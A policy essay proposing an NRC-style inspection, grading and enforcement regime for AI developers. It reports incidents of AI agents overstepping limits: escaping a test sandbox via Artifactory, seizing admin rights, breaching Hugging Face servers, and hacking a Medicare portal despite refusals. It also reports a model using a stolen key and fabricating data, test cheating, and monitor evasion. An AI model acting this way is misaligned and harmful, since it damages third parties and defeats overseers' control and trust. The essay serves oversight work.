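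The time limits also restrict what the evaluators can learn. In four months, Apollo might establish that one training run rewarded deception, which would be valuable. If it finds nothing wrong, readers will know something about the models it examined but very little about the next run, which OpenAI could set up differently. The assessors and everyone they interview also know when the assessors will leave. Resident inspectors learn much of what they know by noticing what has changed since last year, which nobody can do on a four-month visit.

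### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its most important results so far on 5 November. It had spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work began before the October agreement. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, described it as separate from the evaluators the company had pledged to admit. The study is still the best evidence of what outsiders can learn with unusual access.

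METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. One basis for the estimate was the company's scores on its own version of an index that combines many tests, which rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores included three unreleased models, so nobody outside the company could have done the calculation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports that, based on interviews and informal polls, employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive.

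The gap between 12 and two shows why access to data matters as much as access to people. Employees may overestimate their own gains, or they may work much faster on tasks that don't limit the overall pace. An evaluator with only the interviews could have published an alarming number, and one with access only to public models would have missed the newest models. METR warned that the doubling might apply only to well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to test.

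METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI. But Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

The terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR states at the start of the report that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. McCandlish conceded that the redactions made it harder for others to check the work, but defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive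 and could show competitors how to go faster.

The second argument is serious because a full account might have sped up the race that METR was trying to measure. But without that account, the public has little means of testing METR's conclusion. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without publishing any of it, much as an NRC panel checks the grading of a serious finding.

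METR also compared its results with Anthropic's public claims. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

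METR published this disagreement with Anthropic while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. This suggests that METR could reach an unwelcome conclusion and publish it, although investors may not have minded reading that Anthropic's models were improving faster than the company had said.

A review that METR published two weeks earlier is weaker evidence, even though Anthropic redacted nothing from it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. The reviewers call it relatively lightweight. Without the wider data, they could check whether Anthropic's argument made sense, but had little chance of discovering something the company had left out.

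Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The October estimate, that AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, would mean AI by itself raises the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, just under the threshold. But METR thought the true overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times, so a modest error could put Anthropic on either side. By the time it crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. If METR's doubts about the July models are justified, those measures were due by the summer. METR can tell the public that, but it can't make Anthropic carry them out.

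## What could an AI regulator measure and grade?

When an inspector finds a broken generator, the NRC can estimate how much more likely core damage became while it was broken. Nobody can make that estimate for a broken safeguard at an AI company, so a regulator would have no basis for rating the lapse with a probability. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and operators fail, and they broadly agree on which sequences of failures would damage the fuel. AI developers have a few years of records on agents, replace their models every few months, and have no agreed list of the ways a disaster could happen.

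The ROP depends on risk models less than its colour bands suggest. The NRC needs them to grade findings about reactor equipment, to set the Yellow and Red thresholds for shutdowns, to measure the reliability of safety systems, and to decide which equipment inspectors should look at first. It doesn't need them to grade failures in emergency planning, radiation protection and security, to decide whether a company could have foreseen a problem, to count findings with a common cause, or to look up a plant's column in the Action Matrix. Resident inspectors also don't need them to notice that people are ignoring an alarm.

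An AI regulator could copy most of that second group, but it would still need a way to set thresholds. The NRC's simplest method, comparing each plant with the rest of the fleet, works badly with five companies. The regulator could instead base them on limits a company has set for itself, on the company's past results or, for a few subjects, on an obvious target of zero or 100 per cent.

### Five candidate indicators

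The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants developers to report every quarter on how far they have automated their own research. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, it favours figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power spent on autonomous work. Companies' own estimates, such as the researcher hours that AI has replaced, would only supplement these figures. METR's experience at Anthropic supports this preference, since employees' estimates of their own speed-up were about six times the measured speed-up.

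The five indicators below could all meet that standard, at least in part.

| Indicator | Definition | Who holds the data | What a threshold could rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | Confirmed cases of an agent using access nobody gave it, or getting round a restriction, per million runs | The developer, outside testers and victims | The company's past rate, and zero for other organisations' systems |
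| Monitoring coverage | Share of internal agent runs with access to tools that a monitor checks, with somebody on call to respond | The developer | 100 per cent |
| Response time | Hours from an incident to its detection, and from detection to telling those affected | The developer and the affected organisation | Legal deadlines or the company's own |
| Overdue security fixes | Serious known flaws still open after the deadline for repairing them | The developer and its software suppliers | The company's repair deadlines |
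| Tests before internal use | Share of new models that completed every required safety test before staff or other agents could use them | The developer | 100 per cent |

### Unauthorised actions

OpenAI began publishing cases of this kind on 16 September 2026, with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. In one of the first six, a model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county found someone's exposed access key and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made some up, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the six cases don't show how often its models misbehave.

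A rate would be more informative than a handful of cases, but it could still hide the important change. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes OpenAI's review of one of the training runs that produced the main model in the July attack. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant during training, so an indicator that counted every message equally would have stayed Green. But the rate of the more serious ones, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

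A company could also lower its rate by adding runs of simple tasks that give an agent no chance to misbehave. For example, a company that records 40 unauthorised actions in 20 million runs has a rate of 2 per million. Adding 20 million runs of such tasks would lower the rate to 1 per million.

The easiest way for a company to lower its incident count is to avoid looking for incidents. OpenAI learned of many of its incidents only by reviewing old records, and by October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on that review. By then it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A competitor that reviewed nothing could have reported zero. The NRC's inspectors also recorded fewer findings in 2020 because they could inspect less. An AI regulator should therefore publish the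 number of runs a company reviewed alongside the number of problems it found, and should hesitate to give a worse colour to a company that searched harder.

An indicator meant to give early warning also has to define incidents broadly enough to include cases in which nothing was damaged. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it (Fortune, 2026). The company said it hadn't disclosed the episode because it didn't consider it a security incident, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI was right that no clear standard covered the case. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and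 promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concludes that an abandoned wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category cleanly.

The regulator could get some of its data from outside testers rather than the developer. OpenAI has disclosed incidents that occurred while the UK's AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular were testing its models. If testers had to report such incidents directly to the regulator, it could compare their reports with the company's.

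### Monitoring coverage

OpenAI was monitoring its models' written reasoning well before July 2026, but mainly when staff used the models for coding. The Hugging Face attack came from research workloads, where coverage was weaker. OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload that connects a model to tools. Monitoring 100 per cent of these workloads is a reasonable threshold, because anything less would let some agents act unobserved and OpenAI has already accepted the goal.

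Full coverage wouldn't show whether the monitor works. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers, warns that its monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. A company could reach 100 per cent coverage with a cheap monitor that rarely raised an alarm, or send its alerts to a team too small to read them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, raises the possibility that models will, in the longer term, learn to leave the revealing parts out of their written reasoning.

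The amount of work humans review also doesn't show how well they review it, because an engineer could approve 400 changes in a morning without assessing them properly. ARI would have companies report how much of their agents' work a human examines, but it also proposes a test of whether the review is meaningful. Among other conditions, the reviewer must have enough information to assess the work properly and a manageable amount of it to review.

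A better indicator would be the share of planted problems that the system catches, because a company would find it much harder to improve that number without improving safety. The regulator, or an evaluator working for it, could insert 50 simulated escapes into a month's ordinary activity without telling the people on call. If they caught 46 and stopped the agents in time, the score would be 92 per cent. METR did something similar by hand when it attacked the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly test its own controls. The regulator would have to keep writing new simulated escapes, because a company could train its monitor on the kinds it expected.

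### Response time

Response time consists of two intervals, and a company could do well on one and badly on the other. The first runs from the incident to its detection, which may take weeks if nobody is monitoring the activity. The second runs from detection to when the company tells the people affected.

OpenAI has set itself the demanding target of having its monitors notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A regulator could adopt that target as a threshold and use the logs to check whether developers meet it.

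A company could improve its figure by counting an incident as detected only once its investigators were certain what had happened, which might be a month after the first alarm. The definition should therefore date detection from the first alert or employee report that turned out to concern the incident. A company could also improve the figure by closing investigations quickly with no finding, so somebody would have to reopen a sample of those cases.

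OpenAI published its six September cases before it had any deadlines. It had discovered at least two of them 114 days earlier, on 25 May, and the most recent 38 days earlier, on 9 August. Publication matters less than telling a victim, but other developers can't look for a new kind of failure until somebody describes it.

### Overdue security fixes

This is the most conventional of the five measures, and many companies outside AI already track something similar. A regulator could base a threshold on the company's own repair deadlines, much as the NRC bases its cooling-water indicators on limits in a plant's technical specifications.

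A count of overdue fixes would have missed the flaw that OpenAI's agents used to escape to the internet on 8 July. The flaw was in a software-distribution service called Artifactory, and nobody had known about it, so its fix couldn't have been overdue. The indicator could have been Green that day. On 19 July, the agents took over a machine by exploiting a publicly known flaw in its Linux operating system. The count might have given some warning of that, depending on how long a fix had been available.

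A company could improve its score by understating how serious its flaws are, extending its deadlines, or marking a repair as finished after blocking only one way to reach the flaw. The regulator could limit this by using outside severity ratings and retesting some of the repairs. The indicator would then measure basic discipline fairly well, though it would still be a poor measure of whether the company could contain a model that finds new flaws on its own.

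### Tests before internal use

The threshold here is easy to justify, because a company that requires certain tests before its staff use a model should complete all of them. A regulator could compare the date of each test with the date of the model's first use in the access logs.

Internal use is harder to define. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and it was being tested at the time. A rule tied to release would not have applied to it, and a company could avoid a rule tied to "deployment" by calling the work research. The indicator should cover a model from the first time it can use tools, whatever the purpose. Any test that gives the model tools would need safeguards.

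Passing the required tests may not mean much either. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model that was designed to work by itself for long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited use inside the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests hadn't picked up. More generally, CSIS says that some behaviour appears only over long tasks or repeated interactions, so short tests miss it.

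Test results also go out of date. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three levels at which auditors could check an AI company. Assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, because attackers find new techniques and developers keep changing the model. Assurance about surrounding systems, such as access controls and incident response, lasts longer, and assurance about who can make or block a decision lasts longest. A company might test a model in March, train it further until June and still report a completed test. The regulator could prevent this by making results expire after any substantial new training.

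If a regulator could use only two of the five measures, the best would be response times and the detection of planted problems. Both show how well a company handles misbehaviour, and neither rewards the company for finding less of it.

Somebody also has to check the numbers before they reach the regulator. Gomez and colleagues suggest an internal audit team that reports to the company's board, and embedded evaluators could check samples, as NRC inspectors do with plant data. ARI proposes penalising knowingly false reports but protecting companies that correct honest mistakes, and never penalising a company just for making a truthful disclosure. That last protection is worth copying because companies will disclose less if they expect to be penalised for it.

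### Why capability scores make poor indicators

A performance indicator should measure how well a company controls a hazard, not how large the hazard is. The NRC, for example, doesn't give a plant a worse colour for having a larger reactor. Companies and evaluators already publish many scores for what AI models can do, but these measure the size of the hazard, so a regulator shouldn't base colour grades on them.

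Scores can also depend heavily on the tester's choices. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In some runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, meaning that it got the marks without doing the task as intended. METR's 2026 estimate for the model was 11 hours if those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. If the threshold for White were 100 hours, the same set of runs would be graded Green under the first rule and White under the second.

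Either rule may be reasonable. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the work, but it may have shown that it can find a weakness its testers overlooked. A safety regulator would want to know about that ability, but a single figure can't show both results.

Test results also depend on the instructions and software around a model. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into systems outside its assigned task. In early experiments, replacing the lighter instructions and tools that OpenAI uses for testing research models with those it gives its coding customers could cut the rate of break-ins to less than 1 per cent of its original level. A company could choose whichever setup suited its case. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

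Even a precise capability score would create a bad incentive. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could put less effort into drawing out what its model can do, and would then know less about its own risks.

Capability scores are more useful for deciding which safeguards a company needs. ARI would have each developer set thresholds, expressed as test results or model behaviour, at which it must respond. A developer that crossed one would be like a plant that fitted a more powerful reactor. It wouldn't have done anything wrong, but it would have to protect the public better, and the performance indicators could measure whether it did.

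### Criteria for a trial grading

Individual incidents are easier to grade than general performance, because graders can see what happened. The criteria and grades below are illustrative, and no regulator has adopted them. They copy the way the NRC grades emergency-planning failures.

| Colour | What happened outside the company | What failed inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Agents entered no outside system without permission | One safeguard failed and another promptly caught the problem |
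| White | Agents entered an outside system but got only limited, non-sensitive information and no lasting control | The company failed either to contain the agents or to notice them |
| Yellow | Agents took control of another organisation's working systems, or obtained its confidential data | The company failed to do either |
| Red | People died or were seriously hurt, an essential service failed, or a model got beyond recovery | The company noticed but couldn't stop the agents |

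The worse of the two columns determines the colour. Telling the victim late is a separate finding, which is White if the victim remained exposed in the meantime and Green if not. As under the ROP, a failure is a finding only if the company could reasonably have foreseen and prevented it.

### The Hugging Face attack

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym that required them to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full abilities. The agents weren't supposed to reach the internet, but they could use Artifactory to fetch software packages.

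Agents in other training runs had begun leaving each other notes on Artifactory in May. One of the first read, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 26 May agents had used the service to get online, and a team inside OpenAI noticed around that time. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run made themselves administrators of Artifactory.

The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that the test could continue. The agents overloaded the service, which failed late on 4 July. A second alert on 5 July led responders to discover the takeover. They took Artifactory offline, removed the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

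Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into it with credentials that its users had accidentally exposed. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator control of a cluster of machines. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A new alert on 19 July started the investigation in which OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents.

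OpenAI could have foreseen this failure, even though the agents used a flaw in Artifactory that nobody had known about. The NRC wouldn't blame a plant for a hidden manufacturing defect, but OpenAI knew on 5 July that its agents had just taken over the same service, and it restarted the tests two days later. It concedes that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner, and it estimates that its present monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The finding would be that OpenAI resumed a dangerous test without making sure it could contain the agents.

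The finding is Yellow on these criteria because the agents took control of another company's working systems, and OpenAI failed to contain them and did not notice the breach until it was over.

A grader could argue for White because nobody was hurt, the data taken was limited, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. The case for Red is stronger, because the NRC grades a reactor fault by the risk it added, whether or not an accident followed, and agents with these skills might have attacked a hospital instead of a company that hosts models. But grading that possibility would require estimating how likely the agents were to choose such a target, and no accepted model can do that. Yellow is the highest grade that the known consequences support, and a panel that chose Red should say that it was relying on judgement.

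Graders might also disagree about how many findings there are. On 19 July, agents in separate runs used a known flaw to take over a machine inside OpenAI, and used material left over from the earlier attack to regain control of Artifactory. If graders counted this as a second Yellow finding, the ROP's rules would put a company in Column 4 instead of Column 3. An AI regulator would need a rule for when to split an incident into separate findings before its first case, because afterwards everyone involved would know which answer favored them.

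The grade also depends on how far back the grader can look. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Both early alerts fall outside those dates. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) leads with the missed warnings, which it took from OpenAI's own report. An investigator restricted to that week could describe the attack in detail and still be unable to judge whether OpenAI should have seen it coming.

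### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. It failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, so it tried a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the program's files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

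This is White under the left-hand column, because the agent got only limited information and no lasting control. The right-hand column is harder to apply. The agent was allowed to use the internet, so one grader might say that OpenAI failed only by not noticing for weeks, which is also White. Another might say that containing an agent includes stopping it from breaking into the websites it visits. On that reading, OpenAI failed both to contain the agent and to notice what it was doing, so the finding is Yellow.

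Australian officials disagreed in much the same way. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, rated the incident "low" in impact. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", while the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and stressed that the agent had worked around repeated refusals, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. The damage was small, but an agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle could do much more on a more important system. Grading by consequences leads to the lower rating, which is a weakness if the purpose is to catch a dangerous habit early. A regulator could raise the grade by one colour when an agent has knowingly got round a refusal, which would make this case Yellow and probably make the Hugging Face case Red.

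OpenAI's delay would be a second White finding. The company had logged the breach by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September. In the meantime, the portal stayed online with a flaw that OpenAI knew about but had not reported to the operator. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

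### Comparing the delays with nuclear deadlines

| | From the breach to detection | From detection to telling the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days (11 to 19 July) | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | up to 54 days (19 June to 12 August) | at least 29 days |

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.72, has long required the owner of a nuclear plant to notify the NRC within one hour of declaring an emergency. The owner has four hours to report events such as an unplanned shutdown of a running reactor, and eight hours to report several others, including a fault that could have disabled a safety function. The owner normally submits a full written report within 60 days. Under another rule, 10 CFR 73.77, the owner has one hour to report a cyberattack that has impaired the plant's safety, security or emergency functions.

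By that standard, OpenAI acted reasonably fast over Hugging Face once it understood what it had found, and very slowly over Medicare. The comparison isn't exact, because the NRC's deadlines are for telling a regulator, and no AI regulator was expecting a report from OpenAI. The EU's code is a closer comparison. According to The Next Web, it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, counted from when they become aware of it. The Medicare incident may not have been serious enough to qualify, but 29 days would have exceeded either limit.

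How a company gives notice also matters. A plant's staff call an NRC operations centre that is open day and night. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 in the morning, using an address that collects security tips from the public, and nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours. The agency took four more days to confirm the flaw and switch off the portal, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. An AI regulator would need a staffed telephone line and a list of whom to call at each affected agency, neither of which costs much.

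OpenAI's new framework for publishing incidents sets its deadlines in the wrong order. The NRC gives reactor owners the least time to report the most serious events. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed deadline, and OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face incident would have been one of them.

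Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. OpenAI now plans to notify people even when it has only partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that OpenAI had recently told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. The NRC's rules require a short call first and a full report later, which avoids a choice between speed and accuracy. An AI regulator could copy that arrangement now, before anyone agrees on how to calculate the risk.

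## Who could make an AI company act on a bad finding?

A nuclear plant's owner takes the Action Matrix seriously because the NRC can change, suspend or revoke the licence the owner needs to run the reactor. Under 10 CFR 2.202, the agency can make an order effective immediately if public safety requires it or the violation was wilful. The owner can demand a hearing and ask for the order to be lifted in the meantime on the ground that it rests on suspicion rather than adequate evidence. Few disputes get that far. Owners usually agree to a Confirmatory Action Letter, knowing that an order could follow if they refused.

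AI developers hold no such licence. METR could publish its doubt that Anthropic's July models were still below the company's own threshold, but nobody had to act on it. To have the same power over a developer, a government would need to control something the company can't do without, such as access to a market or permission to train large models. That control would also need to cover the company's internal work, because the July attack on Hugging Face came from a test.

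### Europe can take a model off the market

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.

If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also make the company restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

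These powers apply only once a model is on the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, and its preamble suggests that purely internal use usually falls outside the rules too. The main model in the July attack was an unreleased prototype, so the Commission probably couldn't have stopped the test behind the attack. The Act's articles on models also don't let officials enter a company's offices or work there permanently.

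### American states rely on reports and fines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

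Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. As drafted, California's SB 813 would have the state recognise independent verification organisations, and its AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct.

These measures are mostly about information. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, the amount OpenAI was spending every two days in October on reviewing its old records. The duty to follow a published framework may matter more, because a company that promises to stop at a certain threshold can be sued if it continues. But the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons.

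### Washington has mostly asked nicely

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, works through voluntary agreements. The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, gave it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI can't order a company to fix the problems it finds.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, similarly lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access before a wider release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order explicitly rules out using this framework for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

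On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and NDTV Profit reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". A board committee could help if its members were willing to stop a profitable project, but they would still answer to the company.

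The federal government has used a stronger power, export controls, at least once. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the administration lifted export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models around the start of July, ending a standoff. Export controls can restrict who receives a model, but they are a poor way to make a company repair its monitoring because they weren't written for that purpose.

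### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal for compulsory powers is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. Its heaviest duties would fall on developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

Each of these developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could see unredacted records, use the company's systems and talk to its staff. It would cover internal use as well as released models. It would report at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften a report before officials saw it. The company would still choose and pay its own verifier, subject to rules on conflicts of interest.

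The bill's emergency power goes further than Europe's. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

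The threshold is high, though. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Below that level the bill has little force. A company would have to follow its own framework, which would have to meet federal minimum requirements, or risk fines of up to $1 million a day. If a verifier recommended a repair, the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do. The bill doesn't clearly require it to make the repair, although later regulations might.

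The standard for judging safeguards is also loose. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company could justify weaker ones by predicting larger benefits. The NRC, by contrast, doesn't accept a region's need for electricity as a reason to let a plant run with a broken generator.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office confirms that the bill is meant to replace state laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Under the bill, states could not impose new duties on developers for risk disclosure, auditing or incident reporting.

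This has become the main dispute. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws and to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hadn't agreed, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026).

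### Other bills in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others, so it might not apply to the breach that prompted it.

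The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine a model for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, which is the clearest power to force a fix in any of these bills. But if the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an understaffed reviewer would have little effect.

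An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require testing by the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Both proposals are more like licensing a reactor than inspecting one.

| Measure | Status, early December 2026 | Entry and continuing access | Compulsory correction | Halt |
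|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for models | Information and model access on demand, no right of entry | Yes | Restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | California's in force, New York's from January 2027 | Reports to the state, and annual outside audits in Illinois | Mainly through fines | No |
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary | As agreed with the company | No | No |
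| White House Accord | Voluntary | An external auditor | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | House committee | Licensed verifiers, continuously | Limited | Yes, including training and internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House committee | Incident reports | Companies must keep a way to stop their systems | Yes, for systems offered to others |
| American AI Security Act | House committees | Model access before release | As a condition of release | Can delay a release |

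Democrats will control both chambers from January and have promised action on AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but says divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

### An escalation table for AI

The table below is an illustration and uses the trial grades from the last section. It adapts the NRC's five columns.

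| Step | Trigger | Company's duty | Inspection | Possible order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine | All results Green | Report figures every quarter and fix its own problems | Standing access to logs, records and staff | None |
| 2. Local failure | One White | Hold the affected activity, find the cause and repair it | An outsider checks the repair before the activity resumes | A deadline for the repair |
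| 3. Serious failure | One Yellow, or a White repair that didn't work | Look for the same fault in other runs and commission an independent review | A team examines related training, testing and internal use | Limits on the activity, such as no internet access for agents |
| 4. Loss of control | One Red or two Yellows | Stop what the order covers and submit a recovery plan | A full examination with outside experts | A suspension with an end date |
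| 5. Company can't or won't comply | A broken order, or a failed recovery plan | Keep its models secure and shut down the work | Continuous supervision | A ban on training or running large models until officials approve a restart |

The hold at Step 2 would have to start when a failure was discovered, before anyone had assigned it a colour. The NRC took almost 15 months to grade the dropped stator at Arkansas Nuclear One, and an AI company may train several new models in that time.

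Step 2 is also the step that might have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Under the trial criteria, the agents' earlier takeover of Artifactory would probably have been rated White on its own, and OpenAI couldn't have resumed its tests until an outsider had checked the repair. The outsider probably wouldn't have found the unknown flaw in Artifactory, but could have asked why the agents still had any route through a service they had just taken over.

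European law supports most of Steps 2 and 3 for models on the market, and the part of Step 4 that concerns their availability. The Commission can get some of the information for Step 1, but only by asking for it. Europe would need new legislation for standing access, halting training before release, and a licence-like ban at Step 5.

In the United States, state laws provide some of the reports for Step 1 and allow penalties for a Step 2 failure if it also breaks the law or the company's own framework. Everything else in the table needs new legislation. The FRONTIER Act would provide much of Step 1 and create a power for Step 4, but leave Steps 2 and 3 weak. This gap is serious because a regulator will usually choose to make recommendations if its only other option is to order a shutdown.

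### Inspection without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment limits how American officials could get their information. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a company refuses to let them in. A reasonable inspection plan can be enough to get the warrant, even without evidence of a crime.

Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), officials can inspect closely regulated industries without a warrant if the government has a substantial interest, needs surprise inspections to protect it, and works under a law that limits when and what they inspect. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had put only four industries in this category: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. It refused to add hotels, and said that a hotel must be able to take its objection to a neutral decision-maker before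 being punished for withholding its guest records.

AI developers would probably not qualify as a closely regulated industry today, since few detailed rules govern them. A licensing law could change that, especially if it made inspection a condition of the licence. Until then, a law giving officials continuous access to logs should define which logs they can read and provide a fast way to object. Using private verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act does, may not avoid the problem, because courts sometimes treat a private search that the government requires as a government search.

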